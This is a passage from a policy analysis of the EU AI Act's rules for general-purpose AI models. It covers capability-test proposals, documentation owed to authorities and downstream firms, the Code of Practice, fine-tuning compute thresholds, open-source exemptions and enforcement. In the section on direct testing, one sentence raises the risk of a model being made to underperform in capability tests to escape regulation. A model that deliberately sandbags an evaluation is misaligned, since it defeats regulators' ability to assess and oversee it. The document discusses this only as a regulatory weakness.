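The obvious alternative is to test models directly. Before the Act had its final definition, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, compared four ways to identify a general-purpose system:

- how many distinct tasks it can do;
- how well it does them;
- how easily it adapts to new ones;
- whether it develops abilities that its makers did not plan.

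They recommended using the four together, although a high enough result on any one could be enough. They also cited a survey of EU start-ups that shows why a simple test is attractive. Under the draft definition at the time, 45% of the companies said their systems were general-purpose and 13% were unsure.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) offers a more developed proposal. It is a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position. It tests models in four areas: attention and search; understanding and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The questions are drawn from a collection of more than 16,000, each rated for how much of each ability it requires. A model's score in an area is the difficulty level at which the model succeeds half the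 time.

The four scores can then be averaged and compared with a cut-off. Burden and colleagues leave the cut-off to the authorities but show how different values would affect the outcome. The results below use the simple average. The two distilled models are small models trained using DeepSeek's R1.

| Model | Average score | Passes at 3.0 | Passes at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | No | No |
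| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| Distilled R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.85 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| Distilled R1, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |

The scores support the criticism of size as a proxy. The distilled 14-billion-parameter model outscores a Llama model almost 30 times as large, and the smallest Llama model scores poorly even though it has the billion parameters that recital 98 mentions.

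But the cut-offs also have problems. Burden and colleagues suggest that 4.0 matches most people's idea of a general-purpose model and give GPT-4o as an example, though its average score in their results is slightly below that. Even a cut-off of 3.0 would exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo, a close relative of the model behind ChatGPT at its launch in 2022. ChatGPT did much to bring about the rules for general-purpose models, so a test that excludes its early models is probably too strict.

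Direct testing also takes more work than estimating compute. Evaluators have to decide whether a model may use tools such as web search, which can greatly improve its results. Burden and colleagues would like to calibrate the difficulty levels against human performance, but confirming that only one person in 100,000 can solve a problem would mean testing about that many people.

Both studies also raise the risk that developers could deliberately make a model do badly in a test to avoid regulation. The model would keep all its abilities, whereas developers who avoid a compute threshold by stopping just short of 10^23 FLOP give up whatever the extra training would have added.

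## Why model providers must inform the companies that build on them

Recital 101 gives the reason for the documentation duties in Article 53(1) (European Commission, *Recital 101*). One model may underlie many systems, often built by other companies. Those companies need to understand the model well to integrate it into their products and meet their own legal obligations. The Act should therefore lay down "proportionate transparency measures", including documentation that the provider keeps up to date.

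A company that uses a model through an API can observe what the model does, but not how the developer trained it or on what data. Without a legal duty, the company would have to negotiate for that information, and a small software firm has little leverage over a large AI developer. Having the developer document a model once also costs less than having every customer investigate it separately.

Article 53(1)(b) turns this argument into a binding duty, but it covers only companies' obligations under the AI Act, whereas the recital refers to obligations "under this or other regulations". A recruitment firm, for example, also has to comply with EU data protection law and may want to know whether a model can reproduce personal data from its training. The firm could cite the recital, but its better argument is that the article separately requires information that gives "a good understanding of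 the capabilities and limitations" of the model, regardless of which laws the firm has to comply with.

### Two sets of documentation

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes the 2026 amendments, model providers must give documentation to the authorities on request. They must also make information available to any company that intends to integrate the model into its AI system, so a firm that is still comparing models can already ask for it. Employers that only use a finished recruitment tool don't have this right.

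The table compares the minimum contents, which are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* for the authorities and the European Commission's *Annex XII* for downstream providers.

| Information | Authorities (Annex XI) | Downstream providers (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of system | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy, licence, release date and distribution | Yes | Yes |
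| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, plus their maximum size |
| Instructions and tools for integration | Yes | Yes |
| Interaction with other hardware and software, and software versions | No | Yes, where applicable |
| Training, testing and validation data | Type, origin and curation, plus quantity, selection, main characteristics and checks for bias | Type, origin and curation |
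| Training methods and design choices | Yes | No |
| Training compute, training time and energy use | Yes | No |
| Detailed evaluation results and adversarial testing | Only for models with systemic risk | No |

The most surprising omission from Annex XII is evaluation results, the most direct evidence of what a model can and cannot do. Article 53(1)(a) requires them in the documentation for authorities for every general-purpose model, although Annex XI requires the details only when a model poses systemic risk. Developers often publish some benchmark scores anyway, but they choose which ones.

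The Act protects trade secrets differently depending on who receives the information. A developer cannot use trade secrets as a reason to withhold documentation from the authorities, who must keep it confidential under Article 78. The duty to inform downstream providers is "without prejudice to" the protection of trade secrets and intellectual property, so the developer can withhold some information from them. This proviso applies to the whole duty, including the minimum in Annex XII, so a developer might try to withhold an entire item listed there. A court would probably be reluctant to allow this, since the annex would then no longer set a minimum.

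### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves it to providers to decide how to present all this. Most of the practical detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which model providers can sign voluntarily. Signatories commit to:

- document the model by the time they place it on the market, update the documentation, and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release on the EU market;
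- publish contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request information;
- give downstream providers the information intended for them, and answer requests for necessary additional information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances;
- check the quality of the documentation and protect it from unintended changes.

The 14-day limit is a useful addition because Article 53 has no deadline. But it binds only signatories, and they can still withhold trade secrets.

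The chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form* that combines both sets of documentation. Tick boxes show whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. National authorities must request information through the AI Office, which passes on only what they strictly need for their supervisory work.

The form gives downstream providers less information than Annex XII appears to require. The annex lists the number of parameters, but model providers using the form disclose the exact number only to the AI Office and a range to everyone else. Models with 16 billion and 49 billion parameters fall into the same range. This is probably because developers treat the exact size of a model as a trade secret.

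The form also has no field for evaluation results, even though Article 53(1)(a) requires them. Another chapter of the code covers the extra documentation for models with systemic risk. A completed form may not be enough for the provider of a less powerful model, and according to the code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### What a recruitment firm would receive

The firm in the earlier example, which built its applicant-ranking tool on another company's model, gets much more help from Annex XII with some of its high-risk duties than with others.

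| What the firm has to do | What Annex XII supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce risks | Intended tasks and acceptable use policy | Known failures and results of adversarial testing |
| Look for bias against groups of applicants | Type, origin and curation of the training data | The developer's checks for bias, and the languages and regions that the data cover |
| Make sure the tool is accurate and robust | Formats and maximum size of inputs | Test results |
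| Write technical documentation for the tool | Architecture, size and software versions | Training methods and reasons for design choices |

Annex XII sets a minimum, so the firm can ask for more. If the developer has tested how the model ranks CVs, for instance, the results would help the firm understand the model's limitations and comply with the Act. Under Article 53(1)(b), the firm has a good case for receiving at least a summary of them.

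The firm can also do much of the testing itself, by giving the tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the rankings. This would be more informative than the developer's general tests, because the firm's own prompts and filters affect the result. The missing information matters more when the firm finds a bias and wants to correct it, because it may be unable to tell whether the bias comes from the model's training data or from its own product.

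A national authority investigating the tool could obtain the model developer's description of its bias checks through the AI Office, so it might know more about the model than the firm responsible for the tool.

Timing is another difficulty, because until the high-risk rules for recruitment tools start on 2 December 2027, the firm has few obligations under the Act for which it could demand information. The documentation duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027. The order makes sense, since if developers meet that deadline, all general-purpose models that need documentation should have it four months before the firm's high-risk duties begin.

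A tool already on the market by December 2027 is generally exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act. The exemption is narrower for tools intended for public authorities. Replacing the underlying model with a newer one might well be a significant change, and the firm would then need documentation for the new model.

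From December 2027, Article 25(4) will also require the firm and the developer to have a written agreement on information, technical access and other help. Under the current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the agreement is meant to let the firm "fully comply" with its obligations, which goes further than the list in Annex XII. Osborne Clarke also notes a new penalty of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching this requirement. Small companies face the lower of the two amounts.

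### When a modifier becomes a provider

If the recruitment firm fine-tunes the model, it may become a model provider itself and have to document its changes. The Act does not specify when this happens. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission considers that a company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

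A relative threshold treats large and small models alike. Since compute grows with model size, a fixed threshold would make it easier to become a provider by modifying a large model than a small one.

Suppose the original model has eight billion parameters and the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the firm fine-tunes the whole model on two billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements, it uses about 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/2,500 of the threshold. It would need five trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

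A modifier may not know the original compute or be able to estimate it. In that case, the European Commission uses fixed values:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, which is a third of the 10^25 threshold for presuming such risk;
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other models, which is a third of the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

In the example, the second value would lower the limit from five trillion tokens to roughly 700 billion. Companies that modify a model without knowing its training compute therefore face a stricter test whenever the original model used more than 10^23 FLOP. They may often not know it, because under the code's form downstream providers do not receive the training compute, the amount of training data or the exact number of parameters. The result is odd but will rarely matter, because 700 billion tokens is still far more than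 most companies use for fine-tuning.

A modifier that becomes a provider has a lighter documentation duty. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 109*, its obligations "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning", for example by adding new training data sources to the existing documentation. Article 53 does not contain this limit, so a strict reading could require the modifier to document the whole model, including training by another company that it could hardly describe. The European Commission follows the recital, so this difference is unlikely to cause problems in practice. If the original model poses systemic risk, however, the new provider must also meet the extra duties for such models and notify the Commission.

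The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act does not require companies that modify a model to tell the original provider what they have changed. A provider that must keep assessing systemic risk may need to know, and Orrick recommends contract terms on reporting, documentation and audits.

### Open-source models

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The legislators reasoned in recital 102 that such models support research and innovation and are already fairly transparent.

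The European Commission interprets the exemption narrowly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. A model also does not qualify if people can use it only on the provider's own website and have to pay or see advertisements there. The published information must cover the model's capabilities, its limitations and how to integrate it.

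A recruitment firm that builds on an exempt open-source model would still receive much of what Annex XII requires. It would learn less about the training data, because the published parameters do not reveal what the developer trained the model on. For this reason, open-source providers must still publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy.

The exemption does not cover the written agreements that Article 25(4) will require for high-risk systems. That paragraph has its own exemption for open-source components, but it expressly excludes general-purpose models. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download may not know that a recruitment firm uses it, so the requirement could be hard to apply.

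### Enforcement and complaints

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines, including those for misleading answers to a request for information, can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions and intends to use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough.

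The office sent its first requests on 24 August, titled "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, the requests show that the office expects providers to have their documentation ready. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties.

The European Commission wants companies that have not signed the code to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing those measures with the code's. It warns that these companies may receive more requests for information.

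Downstream providers can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (31 July 2026) sets out the procedure. The complainant emails a signed form, in any official EU language, explaining why it counts as a downstream provider and how the model provider has broken the rules. The complaint should allege a breach of Article 53(1)(b), not merely a missed 14-day deadline, because the deadline comes from the voluntary code.

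The complaint cannot be anonymous, which may deter the companies that most need it. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the model provider can get access to the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data from the case for ten years after closing it. A small firm would therefore be openly accusing a supplier its product depends on. People who work with a model provider may be able to use a separate, anonymous whistleblower tool.

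The AI Office's capacity is also a concern. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With limited staff, the office may well prioritize systemic risk over a case where a recruitment firm lacks documentation for the model it uses.

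### Too little information or too much work?

The code's form recommends a length for most of the descriptive answers developers have to write, and these lengths add up to about 3,000 words. Only about 1,100 of those words are for downstream providers. That is very little for a company that has to take legal responsibility for a high-risk product, so the complaint that the information is too thin is fairly convincing.

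The same figures weaken the complaint that the burden is too heavy. Gathering the information is more work than writing it down, especially if a developer did not record the origin of its data or its energy use at the time. Developers of popular models may also get many follow-up questions, but they can reuse their answers, and the code encourages them to consider publishing the documentation. Recital 109 calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply. Annex XI allows the documentation for authorities to vary with a model's size and risk, although Annex XII has no similar wording.

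The European Commission also answers concerns about the burden by pointing to the one-third threshold, which spares most companies that fine-tune models from the provider's duties. But this leaves a gap in the information that reaches companies further along the chain. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles the Act defines. For example, the recruitment firm might buy its model from an intermediary that has fine-tuned another developer's model. If the intermediary stays below the threshold, it owes the firm no documentation under Article 53, and the original developer's documentation does not cover the fine-tuning.

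From December 2027, the written agreement under Article 25(4) should fill this gap for high-risk systems, because Article 25(4) applies to any company that supplies a model for such a system. A company that builds an ordinary chatbot on the intermediary's model will have to negotiate for the information in its contract.
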